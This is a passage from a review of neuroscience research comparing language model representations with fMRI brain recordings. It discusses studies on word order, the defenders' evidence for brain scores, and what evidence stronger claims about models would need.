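A second study, by Aw and others, reported that instruction-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised language models' brain scores, and that models with more world knowledge scored higher. This evidence is weaker because, according to Feghhi and colleagues, the study used shuffled splits on the passages, and because it also used the story recordings that GPT2-xl could predict only at chance. Three of its researchers, AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and Antoine Bosselut, later worked on the Pythia study,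 which used stricter tests and reached a different conclusion.

### When word order decides the meaning

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things to a reader but contain the same words, so any method that simply averages word representations treats them as identical. In ordinary text, sentences with different meanings nearly always have different words too, so a model can score well on brain recordings without representing who did what to whom.

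Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, built 108 sentences to separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. The sentences form six families, each based on a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variations add, remove or replace a part, which keeps most of the meaning, while others rearrange the parts, which changes the meaning but keeps most of the words. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner and answered occasional questions about them.

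For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were. They then correlated these similarities over all the pairs, rather than using an encoding model. If the brain responds very differently to a sentence and its swapped version, but a model gives them almost the same representation, that pair lowers the correlation. The researchers also asked 502 people online to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning.

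Over all pairs of sentences, the models differed little in how well they matched the brain. The differences appeared only within the families, where the sentences share most of their words:

| Method of representing a sentence | Correlation with the brain's language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word representations | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language models (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
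| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word representations for each role, such as who acts | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The language models did better than averaging word representations but worse than the two methods designed to represent sentence structure. The models tended to give swapped sentences representations that were too similar.

The two positive correlations with the brain are very small. They are also hard to interpret, because people's own ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain activity, so a poor match on this measure does not imply poor understanding. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the online participants compared sentences directly and the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

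In the published reviews of *When word order matters*, one reviewer pointed out that the structural methods matched the visual areas most clearly, and that their match elsewhere shrank after allowing for visual activity. The ranking of the four methods stayed the same after that adjustment, but the reviewer also noted that the same model's correlation could be positive under one measure of similarity and negative under another.

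The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any method in the table. The role-based method that best matched the brain also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. A language model can therefore identify who bit whom, although this information isn't prominent in the representations that researchers usually compare with the brain. Fodor and colleagues claim only that the models do not combine words and structure in the way the brain does.

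### What defenders can claim

Defenders of brain scores have evidence that the simple explanations don't fully account for them. In a 2024 paper, Merlin and Toneva altered pretrained language models in two ways and compared the versions to control for different kinds of information. They found that better next-word prediction and word-level information did not fully explain the gains in brain score. Guo and colleagues cite this result, along with an experiment in which Greta Tuckute and others used sentences generated with a language model to drive and suppress activity in people's language network. Controlling the brain's response to new sentences is a harder test than predicting existing recordings, and a model that had only learned the scanner's drift would fail it.

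Some other evidence for the defenders comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which compared 630 models with fMRI recordings. Language models that performed better also matched the brain better (r = 0.89). But this result is less relevant here because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures, so it concerns the meaning of what they saw and not how they understood language.

A model with a high score can still be a useful tool. A neuroscientist who wants to predict how a listener will respond to a story, for example, may not care why the prediction works. *Only Brains Align with Brains* argues that models used as tools should meet different criteria from models meant to explain how the brain computes. Even Toneva, who wants to use AI models as model organisms, grants that they "were not built to explain the brain".

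Stronger claims need more evidence:

| Claim about a language model | Evidence needed besides a high score |
|---|---|
| It predicts brain activity for new text | Tests on whole stories or scanner runs that the regression has not seen |
| Its knowledge of language makes this possible | A clear lead over word rate, position, fixed word representations and random numbers of the same size |
| It matches the brain better than another model does | The same recordings and analysis for both, with the same number of features |
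| It computes as the brain does | The same relations between brain areas, and selective losses when researchers remove one kind of information |
| It understands what it reads | Tests of understanding, since brain scores level off while reasoning still improves |

Experiments that change how well a model predicts the brain are relevant to the second and fourth claims. Merlin and Toneva, for example, trained models to predict the brain badly. Such experiments can show that brain-related information also matters for language tests, which a brain score alone cannot show. It also helps to examine which parts of a model's representation produce the match, as *Back to the Feature* does with ECoG recordings. That paper criticises the habit of reporting a single number.

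This affects brain-tuning because the tuning objective is itself a kind of brain score. If length, position and word rate explain much of a recording, a model can lower its training error by making these properties more prominent, without learning anything new about language. Schwartz and colleagues partly guarded against this by including separate inputs for word length and frequency. Researchers could go further by removing whatever simple features predict from the recordings before tuning. The remaining signal would be weaker and noisier, but a gain from training on it would be much harder to attribute to those features.
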